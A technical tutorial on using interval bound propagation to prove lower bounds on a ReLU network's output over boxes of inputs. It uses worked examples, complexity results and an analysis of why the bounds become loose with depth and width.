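# Bounding the minimum of a neural network over a box of inputs with interval arithmetic

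## What a lower bound over a box proves

Neural network verification means proving statements about a trained network's output for every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tested. A common statement is that the output never drops below a fixed number. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the fastest standard way to prove this. It computes a lower bound, a number that cannot exceed the network's smallest output over the set. If the lower bound is at least the fixed number, the statement is proved. Otherwise, the statement may still be true, but IBP has not proved it.

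A feed-forward network, as Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines it, is a sequence of layers in which the output of one layer is the input of the next. Each layer takes a vector x and computes f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants (the biases) and f is an activation function. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network small enough to work through by hand is

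V(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1.

The network's first layer has two neurons, one for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference. Its second layer subtracts the second neuron's value from the first's and adds 1.

### The question and who asks it

A box is a set of inputs in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval. For example, the unit square is a box with x1 and x2 each between 0 and 1. To check a larger region, a verifier usually covers it with a grid of boxes, called grid cells, and checks them one at a time. For a cell B and a threshold c, it tries to prove that the network's output V(x) is at least c for every x in B, or equivalently that the minimum of V over B is at least c. An upper limit on the output can be checked the same way after flipping the output's sign. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example of an upper limit,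 from 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. If the other aircraft is at least about 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500.

The researchers who most need such bounds are those who verify learned controllers and those who verify classifiers under small input changes. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) train a controller together with a second network, a reach-avoid supermartingale, which proves that the system reaches a target while avoiding an unsafe set with probability at least p. The proof requires, among other things, that the second network's output be at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere in the unsafe set, so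 a probability of 0.9 means a threshold of 10. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. Its box contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some ε, and the quantity to bound is the score of the right class minus the score of a wrong one, with threshold 0.

### Why sampling cannot settle it

Evaluating V at many points of the cell does not by itself prove a lower bound, because the smallest sampled value is never below the true minimum and is usually above it. For example, at the four points of the unit square whose coordinates are 0.25 or 0.75, the example network gives 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. All four values are above a threshold of 1.2, but at (0.5, 0) the value is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1. Samples can support a proof only together with a limit on how fast V changes between them (a Lipschitz constant).

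A finer grid of samples would soon reveal this violation in two dimensions, but that approach fails as the number of inputs grows. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) consider an image of a handwritten 8 in which each of 84 bright pixels may become brighter. If the pixels are stored as 64-bit numbers, there are more than 10^1154 such images.

A guided search does better than blind sampling, but it can still miss violations. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a small network that looked robust under projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most harms the classification. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search of the same set found an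 image that the network classified as a "two". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems that all have violations, some deliberately planted where gradient searches have trouble finding them. A verifier that reports one of these problems as proved most likely has a bug.

### Why exact minimisation is expensive

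The exact minimum is easy to find for the example network. On the unit square x1 + x2 is never negative, so the first ReLU passes its input on unchanged. The second depends on the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 ≥ x2 the network equals 2·x2 + 1, and where x1 ≤ x2 it equals x1 + x2 + 1. Both expressions are linear and have minimum 1 on their part of the square, so the true minimum is 1. The same method works on any ReLU network, because fixing whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative leaves a linear problem to solve. But with n ReLUs there can be up to 2^n combinations of signs. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

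Clever search avoids most of these combinations in practice, and Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, did prove several properties of those networks. But no method is known that is fast on every network, and there is strong reason to think that none exists. In the appendix to *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues argue that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by translating the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, by "or", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, the expression

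1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Negation is 1 − x. Adding the results for all n clauses gives an output that reaches n exactly when the formula has a solution. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the output stays below n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, which nobody knows how to do.

The original proof had a gap. Network inputs range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, and if every variable is set to 1/2, every clause comes out as true whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network to exclude such in-between values, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it excludes nothing. They replaced it with

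ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, and Katz and colleagues published their own repair of the sub-network in an extended version. The conclusion stands.

The threshold question is also hard, even though it concerns a single output and a plain box. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard for statements of the form "no violation exists") for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their result holds for any threshold and any fixed input set that contains an open set, which includes every box with some width in each coordinate. The difficulty therefore comes from the network, not from a complicated input region. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial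 time if the number of ReLUs is bounded.

These statements concern the worst case, but exact verification can also be slow in ordinary use. Gehr and colleagues report that on networks with 1,200 or more neurons, Reluplex took hours on properties that their own approximate analyser verified within a few minutes. A grid verifier has to repeat the check for every cell, and a grid with 100 divisions along each of two axes already has 10,000 cells.

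### Soundness and incompleteness

IBP is fast but inexact. It passes the box through the network layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. According to Gowal and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network. The lower limit on the final output is the lower bound for the cell. In exact arithmetic, this bound is never above the true minimum, so if it is at least c, V(x) is at least c at every point of the cell.

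A verifier is sound if every statement it claims to prove is true. It is complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it handles. A verifier based on IBP is sound but incomplete. For the example network on the unit square, IBP gives a lower bound of 0, but the true minimum is 1. The bound is too low because IBP combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, 0, with the largest value of the second, 1, although no single input produces both. The difference between the true minimum and the lower bound is called the gap, which is 1 here.

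A program that returned minus one million for every cell would be sound for most networks but would prove nothing of interest. A bound's usefulness depends on how close it is to the true minimum and how much computation it takes. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the gap with four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the function 2·x1 − x2. The function is never below −1 on these points. But the smallest box around them also contains (0, 3), where the function equals −3, so an analysis that uses boxes cannot prove that the function stays above −2, while one that uses tighter shapes can. When the input set is itself a box, enclosing it in a box adds no extra points, but a similar loss appears in later layers, where the possible combinations of neuron values no longer fill a box.

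The vocabulary varies between papers. *FAME* (2026) describes soundness as "no false positives" and completeness as "no false negatives", where a positive is a property that the verifier has certified. An engineer who thinks of a warning as the positive would swap the two labels. The term "false alarm" avoids this confusion because it means a warning about a cell in which nothing is wrong.

### Three outcomes for a cell

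A verifier that computes a lower bound and also tries some points can end in one of three ways. If the lower bound reaches the threshold, the cell is proved. If some point in the cell has a value below the threshold, that point refutes the claim, and it is a real violation (some papers call it a hard violation). If neither happens, the cell is undecided. All three occur for the example network on the unit square, depending on the threshold:

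| Threshold | Lower bound from IBP | Value at (0.5, 0) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | proved |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | undecided |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | refuted |

A cell is flagged when its lower bound is below the threshold. The cell is flagged in the last two rows of the table with the same bound, so the bound alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. The flag is a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5, since the true minimum is 1, but it marks a real violation at a threshold of 1.2. A verifier that hadn't tried the point (0.5, 0) or a similar point would have to report both cases as undecided.

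IBP proves a harmless cell exactly when the gap (the true minimum minus the lower bound) is no larger than the margin (the true minimum minus the threshold). Otherwise the cell raises a false alarm. With a threshold of 0, the margin and the gap are both 1, so the proof just succeeds. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin shrinks to 0.5 and the proof fails, although the network and the bound are the same. A loose bound can therefore be good enough when the margin is large, but even a much tighter one may fail when the margin is small.

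Further computation may resolve an undecided cell. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that tightens lower and upper bounds on the true optimum, and stops as soon as the lower bound certifies the property or the upper bound yields a counterexample. One real violation disproves the property for the whole region, but proving the property requires verifying every cell.

### Where the method comes from

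IBP combines two older ideas. Ramon Moore set out interval arithmetic in a 1966 book. It replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it and calculates with the intervals. For example, a number between 0 and 1 plus a number between 2 and 5 lies between 2 and 6. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general theory of running a program on sets of values instead of single ones. The analyst chooses a family of shapes to describe the sets, then replaces each step of the program with one that takes a shape and returns a shape containing every value the original step could produce from it. If the shapes are boxes, this amounts to interval arithmetic.

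Gehr and colleagues brought abstract interpretation to neural networks of realistic size in 2018. Their analyser, AI2, proved properties of image classifiers with 53,000 neurons, and it proved substantially more of them with zonotopes (a kind of slanted box) than with plain boxes. In the same year, Gowal and colleagues kept the plain boxes and trained the network to make the bound tight. For pixel changes of up to 0.1 on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, this cut the share of test images without a certificate from 3.67%, the best earlier result, to 2.23%. Interval bound propagation (IBP) remains loose on networks that were not trained for it.

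Žikelić and colleagues apply the same layer-by-layer computation to the cells of a grid and call it interval arithmetic abstract interpretation, or IA-AI. Plain intervals are now the simplest of a family of bound-propagation methods. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks IBP as the fastest and least precise of these methods; the more precise ones bound each neuron by linear functions instead of two constants. Tools from this family have won every recent edition of VNN-COMP.

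## Propagating a box through the network

IBP computes an interval [l, u] for every neuron, where l is a lower limit on the neuron's value and u is an upper limit. At the input layer, the limits are the edges of the cell. For each later layer, IBP turns limits on the layer's inputs into limits on its outputs. In a feed-forward network, this takes two rules, one for the affine part of the layer (the weights and biases, Wx + b) and one for the activation function.

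### Affine layers

A neuron computes z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, where each xj lies in [lj, uj]. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so z is smallest when every term wj·xj is smallest. That happens at xj = lj if wj is positive and at xj = uj if wj is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of two values. Adding these smallest terms and b gives the lower limit on z. Using the opposite end of each interval gives the upper limit.

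For a whole layer, let W⁺ be the matrix W with zeros in place of its negative entries, and W⁻ the matrix W with zeros in place of its positive entries. Then

lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

TorchLean's *Verification*, the documentation of a verifier written in the proof assistant Lean, gives an example in which x1 lies in [0, 1], x2 lies in [−1, 2], and a neuron computes 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5. The lower limit is 3·0 − 2·2 + 0.5 = −3.5, and the upper limit is 3·1 − 2·(−1) + 0.5 = 5.5. The neuron takes these values at (0, 2) and (1, −1), so the rule is exact for a single neuron.

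Using Wl + b and Wu + b as the new limits at every layer only evaluates the network at two opposite corners of the cell, which proves nothing about the rest of it. Take the example network V(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1 on the cell [0, 1] × [−1, 0]. V equals 0 at the corner (0, −1) and 1 at the corner (1, 0), but V(1, −1) = 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, which is lower than either. With the correct choice of ends, IBP returns a lower bound of −1 for this cell.

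Gowal and colleagues write the same rule in a cheaper form. Each input interval has a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2, so that l = c − r and u = c + r. Substituting these into the lower limit gives

W⁺(c − r) + W⁻(c + r) + b = (W⁺ + W⁻)c − (W⁺ − W⁻)r + b = Wc + b − |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The upper limit becomes Wc + b + |W|r in the same way. The new centre is therefore Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r. In TorchLean's example, the centres are 0.5 and 0.5 and the radii are 0.5 and 1.5. The new centre is 3·0.5 − 2·0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the new radius is 3·0.5 + 2·1.5 = 4.5, which again gives [−3.5, 5.5].

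The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius calculation uses the absolute values of the weights, so a weight of −2 widens the interval as much as a weight of 2. This form takes two matrix multiplications per layer instead of the four in the first form. It also works for convolutional layers, because a convolution is an affine function.

### Activation functions

An increasing function f preserves order: if l ≤ z ≤ u, then f(l) ≤ f(z) ≤ f(u). The rule for an increasing activation function is therefore to apply it to both ends of the interval. It works for ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs but never decreases, and for three common smooth functions: the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the hyperbolic tangent tanh, and softplus, log(1 + e^z), which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Applied to the interval [−1, 1], they give:

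| Function | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 |
| sigmoid | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| tanh | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| softplus | 0.313 | 1.313 |

For a function that both rises and falls, checking the endpoints is not enough, because its smallest value may lie inside the interval. For example, x² on [−1, 2] equals 1 and 4 at the endpoints but 0 at x = 0, so a verifier that used 1 as the lower limit would be unsound. The correct lower limit for x² is 0 if the interval contains 0, and otherwise the smaller of the endpoints' squares. The upper limit is the larger square in either case.

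Sine has infinitely many turning points, so its smallest and largest values on an interval may not be at the ends. On [0, π], for example, it is 0 at both ends but reaches 1 in the middle. The general method is to evaluate the function at both ends and at every turning point inside the interval, then take the smallest and largest results. For sine, this means checking whether the interval contains a peak (π/2 plus a multiple of 2π) or a trough (−π/2 plus a multiple of 2π).

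Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, note that most activation functions used in practice are monotone, and that handling arbitrary functions is impractical. PReLU, a common activation function, can be monotone or not depending on training. It returns z for positive inputs and a·z for negative ones, where the network learns the slope a. The image decoder in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* uses it. If a is at least 0, the function never decreases and the rule for increasing functions applies. If training produced a slope of −0.5, evaluating the function only at the ends of [−1, 1] would give 0.5 and 1, missing the minimum of 0 at z = 0. A verifier therefore has to check the learned slope before choosing a rule.

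Some networks also multiply two neurons together. To bound the product, interval arithmetic multiplies each limit of one interval by each limit of the other and takes the smallest and largest of the four results. For [−1, 1] times [−3, −2], the four products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the bounds are [−3, 3]. Albarghouthi (2021) shows in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that multiplying only lower limit by lower limit and upper by upper can fail. In this example it gives "[3, −2]", which is not an interval.

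### Why the result is a lower bound

Albarghouthi calls the interval version of a function f sound if f(x) lies in the output interval for every x in the input interval. Both rules are sound, and induction over the layers shows that the interval version of the whole network is too.

For every input x in the cell, every neuron takes a value between its two limits. The proof is by induction on the layers. The claim is true at the input, where the limits are the edges of the cell. Suppose it is true for layer k − 1. Then the values that enter layer k lie in a known box. The affine rule gives the smallest and largest value of each neuron over that box, so the neuron's value at x lies between them. The activation function preserves order, so applying it to these two limits gives limits on the value after activation. The claim is therefore true for layer k and, by induction, for the output.

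If L is the lower limit on the output, then V(x) ≥ L for every x in the cell, including the point where V is smallest. L therefore cannot exceed the true minimum.

The box at a hidden layer usually contains combinations of neuron values that no input produces. The lower bound is still valid, because minimising over a larger set cannot raise the minimum. For the same reason, a verifier can widen any interval along the way and still get a valid bound.

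The same argument works for networks that are not a simple chain of layers, such as those with connections that skip a layer. The verifier orders the operations so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and the induction follows that order. TorchLean structures its proof this way, with a local rule for each operation it supports and theorems, checked in Lean, that combine these rules into a guarantee for the whole network. The guarantee for the rules as stated here assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding on a computer needs separate treatment.

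### The algorithm and its cost

For a network whose activation functions are all increasing, the procedure fits in a few lines:

```
function IBP(layers, l, u):
    for each layer (W, b, f):
        c = (l + u) / 2
        r = (u - l) / 2
        m = W·c + b
        s = |W|·r
        l = f(m - s)
        u = f(m + s)
    return l, u
```

The last layer often has no activation function, in which case f(z) = z. If the cell is a single point, r is 0 at every layer and the loop becomes an ordinary evaluation of the network. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan et al., 2026) relies on this property. Its method repeatedly splits a problem into smaller parts, and the two bounds on a part coincide once it contains only a single case.

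The pass has to compute upper limits even when only the lower bound matters, because computing a lower limit in a later layer multiplies each negative weight by the upper limit of its input. Verifiers of learned certificates use both limits. For example, *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) describes a verifier that divides a system's possible random disturbances into cells and uses IBP's upper limits on those cells to bound the certificate's expected next value from above.

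Most of the computation in an IBP pass is the two matrix multiplications per layer, W·c and |W|·r. An ordinary evaluation needs only one per layer, so an IBP pass takes about twice as much computation. The certificate networks of Žikelić and colleagues have two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs and one output. For a system with two state variables, such a network has 2·128 + 128·128 + 128·1 = 16,768 weights, so one evaluation takes 16,768 multiplications and one IBP pass takes 33,536. Bounding 10,000 cells takes about 335 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do quickly. The time is also predictable, because it depends on the size of the network and not on the width of the cell or how many ReLUs change sign inside it. The time for an exact search can vary enormously.

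A verifier can run the loop once for all 10,000 cells by placing their centres side by side as the columns of one matrix and their radii as the columns of another. Each layer then multiplies W by the first matrix and |W| by the second, adds b to every column of the first product, and applies f to every entry. This works because every cell goes through the same operations and no cell's result depends on another's. Graphics processors are built for large matrix products, and Albarghouthi points out that an efficient implementation on real networks has to use these processors. Storing two limits for each of 128 neurons in 10,000 cells takes only about 10 megabytes, since there are 2.56 million numbers at four bytes each. If the cells don't all fit in memory, the verifier can split them into batches.

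Grid cells are often already given as a centre and a radius. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) defines a cell by its centre and a mesh size τ, and the radius is τ/d in each of the d coordinates. A batch can mix cells of different mesh sizes because each column has its own radius. If all cells have the same mesh size, the verifier can compute |W|·r for the first layer once and reuse it for every cell.

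### The example network on the unit square

On the cell [0, 1] × [0, 1], both inputs of the example network have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5.

The first neuron, x1 + x2, has centre 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its interval is [0, 2]. The second, x1 − x2, has centre 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the same radius of 1, so its interval is [−1, 1]. Applying ReLU to the endpoints leaves [0, 2] unchanged and turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1].

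In the output layer, the lower limit uses the smallest first value and the largest second value, which gives 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. The upper limit uses the largest first value and the smallest second value, which gives 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. IBP therefore returns [0, 3].

The two cases that gave the true minimum of 1 also give the true maximum. Both expressions, 2·x2 + 1 and x1 + x2 + 1, are largest at the corner (1, 1), where they equal 3, so the true range is [1, 3].

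| Quantity | Interval from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| V | [0, 3] | [1, 3] |

Every hidden interval is exact, and so is the upper limit on the output, but the lower limit is too low by 1. With a threshold of 0.75, the property holds by a margin of 0.25, but the verifier flags the cell, which is a false alarm.

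IBP's lower bound is sometimes exact. TorchLean's demonstration network has two inputs and three hidden ReLUs with the weights (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6) and the biases 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The output weights are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the output bias is 0.4. On the cell [0.4, 0.6] × [0.7, 0.9], the hidden intervals are [0.28, 0.34], [0.60, 0.74] and [0.92, 1.14], and the output interval is [1.904, 2.256]. Evaluating the network at the corner (0.4, 0.7) also gives 1.904, so the lower bound is exact. This happens because all the weights are positive, so the same corner minimizes every neuron.

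### Merging affine layers

If two affine layers follow each other with no activation function in between, they amount to a single affine layer:

W2(W1·x + b1) + b2 = (W2·W1)x + (W2·b1 + b2).

Merging two consecutive linear layers, with weights W1 and W2, doesn't change the function the network computes, but it can change the bound IBP returns. For an input box of radius r, propagating through the layers one at a time gives the radius |W2|·|W1|·r, and propagating through the merged layer gives |W2·W1|·r. The merged radius is never larger, because positive and negative terms can cancel in W2·W1 before IBP takes absolute values.

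This matters most at the end of a classifier, where we want to bound the difference between two scores. TorchLean gives an example with one input x in [0, 1] and the scores x and x − 0.1. The first score is always larger by 0.1. Bounding the scores separately gives the intervals [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.9], so the lower bound on the difference is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which is too loose to show that the first score is larger. Merging the subtraction into the layer that computes the scores gives x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1, an exact bound with no extra computation. Gowal and colleagues do this for the right class paired with each wrong class, both when they verify a classifier and when they train it.

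Merging does not always tighten the bound. A layer that only rescales each coordinate, such as one that normalises the inputs, cannot produce any cancellation, so merging it with its neighbour saves time but leaves the bound unchanged. Merging can add work when the middle layer is narrow. Going from 1,000 neurons to 10 and back to 1,000 takes 20,000 weights in two layers but 1,000,000 in one. A verifier can never merge across a ReLU, and the example network has one between its two affine layers, so merging cannot remove its gap.

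### Comparing before or after the output function

Žikelić and colleagues need certificates that are never negative, so they apply softplus to the network's output g, which gives V = log(1 + e^g). Softplus is increasing, so V is at least the threshold T exactly when g ≥ log(e^T − 1). The verifier can therefore check either inequality and flag the same cells, apart from rounding.

Forgetting this conversion affects lower and upper limits differently, because softplus always returns more than its input. For a lower limit, checking g ≥ T with the original threshold is sound but stricter than necessary. The difference hardly matters at T = 10, where the converted threshold is 9.99995. For an upper limit, using the original threshold is unsound. The certificate must be at most 1 on all initial states, which requires g ≤ log(e − 1), or about 0.541. A verifier that accepted any g up to 1 would let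 V rise to 1.313.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the verifier measures it before or after the output function. If the true minimum of g is −1 and the lower bound is −5, the gap is 4 before the softplus but only about 0.31 after it. The bound is equally good in both cases, so gaps are comparable only if they are measured on the same side of the output function.

Classifiers often end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so the right class has the higher probability exactly when it has the higher score. The verifier can therefore drop the softmax and check the difference of scores.

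Whether the verifier computes the bound before or after applying an exponential matters if it subtracts something from the bound before comparing. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* describes a network V whose exponential is the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a required probability of 0.9999, the threshold in the unsafe set is 10,000 after the exponential and log(10,000), or about 9.21, before it. That comparison gives the same result either way. But another condition requires the certificate to decrease on average from one step to the next, and to check it the verifier must subtract an allowance for how much the next value can vary within the cell.

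In the paper's example, the lower bound on V is 5. Subtracting an allowance of 0.02 and then taking the exponential gives about 145.5. Taking the exponential first gives 148.4, but the allowance must then cover the steepest part of the exponential, where the slope is 10,000. The allowance grows to 200, and the result is −51.6. The check must then fail, because it requires an average of positive values to be below this negative number. To reach 145.5 this way, the verifier would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension.

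## Why the bound falls below the true minimum

An interval records a neuron's lowest and highest possible values, but not which inputs produce them. When a later layer combines two neurons that depend on the same inputs, IBP therefore treats them as if they could vary independently. Numerical analysts call this the dependency problem. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates it with the function x − x, which is always 0. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

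The error grows with the number of shared variables. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) add the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables in [−1, 1]. The sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. Bounding the two expressions separately and adding the intervals gives [−5, 9].

### Combinations that no input produces

The example network's two ReLUs output a and b, so V = a − b + 1. On the unit square, V could reach IBP's lower bound of 0 only if a = 0 and b = 1 at the same input. But a is 0 only at (0, 0), where b is also 0, and b is 1 only at (1, 0), where a is also 1. V equals 1 at both points.

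The pairs (a, b) that occur form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Where x1 ≥ x2, both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so a − b = 2·x2 and a + b = 2·x1. Since x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ 1, it follows that b ≤ a and a + b ≤ 2. Where x1 ≤ x2, b is 0. The triangle fills half of IBP's box for the pair, [0, 2] × [0, 1]. V reaches its minimum of 1 along the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where a = b. IBP takes its lower bound from the box's corner (0, 1), which lies outside the triangle. Its upper bound is exact because it comes from the corner (2, 0), which is in the triangle.

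How much IBP loses depends on how a network computes its function, and not only on the function. Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0 and 0 for x ≥ 1 and falls in a straight line in between. Two networks that compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

On the interval [0, 2], the first network gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The second gives ReLU([−1, 1]) = [0, 1], which is exact. The first result is looser because x reaches the output by two routes, which IBP treats as independent even though both depend on the same x, while the second network has only one route. Baader and colleagues make the same point with two other networks for this function, for which IBP returns [0, 1.5] and [0, 1] on the interval [0, 1].

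### The same loss in linear layers

Without its ReLUs, the example network computes (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 1 = 2·x2 + 1, which ranges over [1, 3] on the unit square. IBP returns [0, 2] − [−1, 1] + 1 = [0, 4]. The lower bound is still 1 below the true minimum, so the ReLUs did not cause the gap. With the ReLUs, the upper bound drops from 4 to 3 because they cut off the negative values of x1 − x2.

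Merging the two layers would remove the gap, because the merged radius |W2·W1|r is exact and the layer-by-layer radius |W2|·|W1|r is larger. Here W1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W2 is the row (1, −1), and both inputs have radius 0.5. W2·W1 is then (0, 2), which gives an exact radius of 1, while |W2|·|W1| is (2, 2), which gives a layer-by-layer radius of 2.

Each entry of W2·W1 is a sum over all paths from one input to one output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The input x1 reaches the output along two paths, with products 1 and −1, which cancel. The two paths from x2 both have the product 1, so they add up to 2. IBP adds the absolute values of the products, which gives 2 for both inputs. All of the excess comes from x1, which has no effect on the output.

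In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding formula for any number of linear layers. They define tightness as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. It is 1 when IBP is exact, close to 0 when IBP is very loose, and 0.5 in the example. The formula also applies to a ReLU network on any cell where no ReLU changes sign, because the network is linear there.

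### Growth with depth and width

Adding layers can multiply the excess. Let H be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first layer of the example network. Suppose every layer multiplies its input by H, with no biases or ReLUs, and the input box has radius r in both coordinates. Every entry of |H| is 1, so the IBP radius doubles at every layer. But H·H is twice the identity matrix, so the exact radius doubles only once every two layers.

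| Layers | Exact radius | IBP radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2r | 4r | 2 |
| 4 | 4r | 16r | 4 |
| 10 | 32r | 1,024r | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024r | 1,048,576r | 1,024 |

H turns a square by 45 degrees (with a reflection) and lengthens its sides by a factor of √2. IBP encloses the tilted square in an upright one, whose sides are longer by another factor of √2, and passes the larger square to the next layer. That layer would have turned the tilted square upright again, but IBP has already added the corners outside it. Krukowski and colleagues call this the wrapping effect, a term from the study of dynamical systems, where it makes interval bounds on a system's path too loose over many small time steps.

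Interval bound propagation (IBP) gets looser with every layer when the layers have n neurons and their weight matrices are random orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections and so preserve lengths. One such map takes a box of radius 1 to a tilted box, and the smallest upright box around it has a radius of about √(2n/π). Several random orthogonal maps in a row amount to a single one, so the exact radius stays at about √(2n/π) however many layers there are, while IBP multiplies the radius by this factor at every layer. With 128 neurons the factor is about 9, so after three layers the exact radius is about 9 and the IBP radius about 736. This growth depends on the maps being random, since IBP is exact on the identity map, which is also orthogonal.

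Wider layers also loosen the bound. Mao and colleagues consider two linear layers with independent, normally distributed weights of mean zero and d neurons between them. The exact radius involves a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it grows like √d. IBP adds the absolute values of the same products, so its radius grows like d. The expected exact radius divided by the expected IBP radius is about √(π/(2d)), or 0.11 for 128 neurons and 0.056 for 500. Rescaling the weights doesn't change this ratio because it multiplies both radii by the same factor. For a wide two-layer ReLU network, the ratio is larger by a factor of about √2.

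The ratio falls exponentially with the number of layers. For L random linear layers, it is at most the two-layer ratio for the narrowest inner layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). The two-layer ratio is about 0.056 for an inner layer of 500 neurons, so for six layers with at least 500 neurons in each inner layer, the ratio is at most about 0.056³, or 0.0002.

These figures describe untrained networks, but ordinary training does not fix the problem. Mao and colleagues measured a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst images that projected gradient descent can find. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the network's tightness was 0.001, so the IBP radius was about a thousand times the exact one. Training on the IBP bounds instead gave a tightness of 0.803.

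The measurements are strictly valid only for boxes so small that no ReLU's input changes sign. To test them on larger boxes, Mao and colleagues compared them with exact optimisation on a small network for handwritten digits. The average relative error was at most 0.5% for pixel changes of up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

### When the bound is exact

IBP's lower bound equals the true minimum if a single input produces all the neuron values used to compute it. The simplest case is a network with nonnegative weights and increasing activation functions, like TorchLean's demonstration network, where the lower corner of the cell minimises every neuron. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) gives the same condition on weights and activations as sufficient for a network to be monotone, meaning that its output never falls when an input rises, and uses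 monotone networks as safety certificates.

The lower bound is exact, even with negative weights, if for each input all paths to the network's single output have weight products of the same sign. The bound uses the input's lower end on every path if that sign is positive and its upper end if it is negative, so the calculation uses the same corner of the cell for all neurons. For example, in the network ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), both paths from x1 have the product 1 and both paths from x2 have the product −1. On the unit square, IBP returns a lower bound of −1, which is the network's value at (0, 1). The network V fails this condition because the two paths from x1 have products of opposite signs.

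For two linear layers, Mao and colleagues show that the sign condition is necessary as well as sufficient for exact bounds on every box. The condition severely restricts networks with many outputs. With d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, a designer can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the merged matrix, or 19 of 100 when d is 10. With a single output, the condition is milder but still forces V to be monotone in each input, which rules out a certificate that is low around a target in the middle of the region and high on every side.

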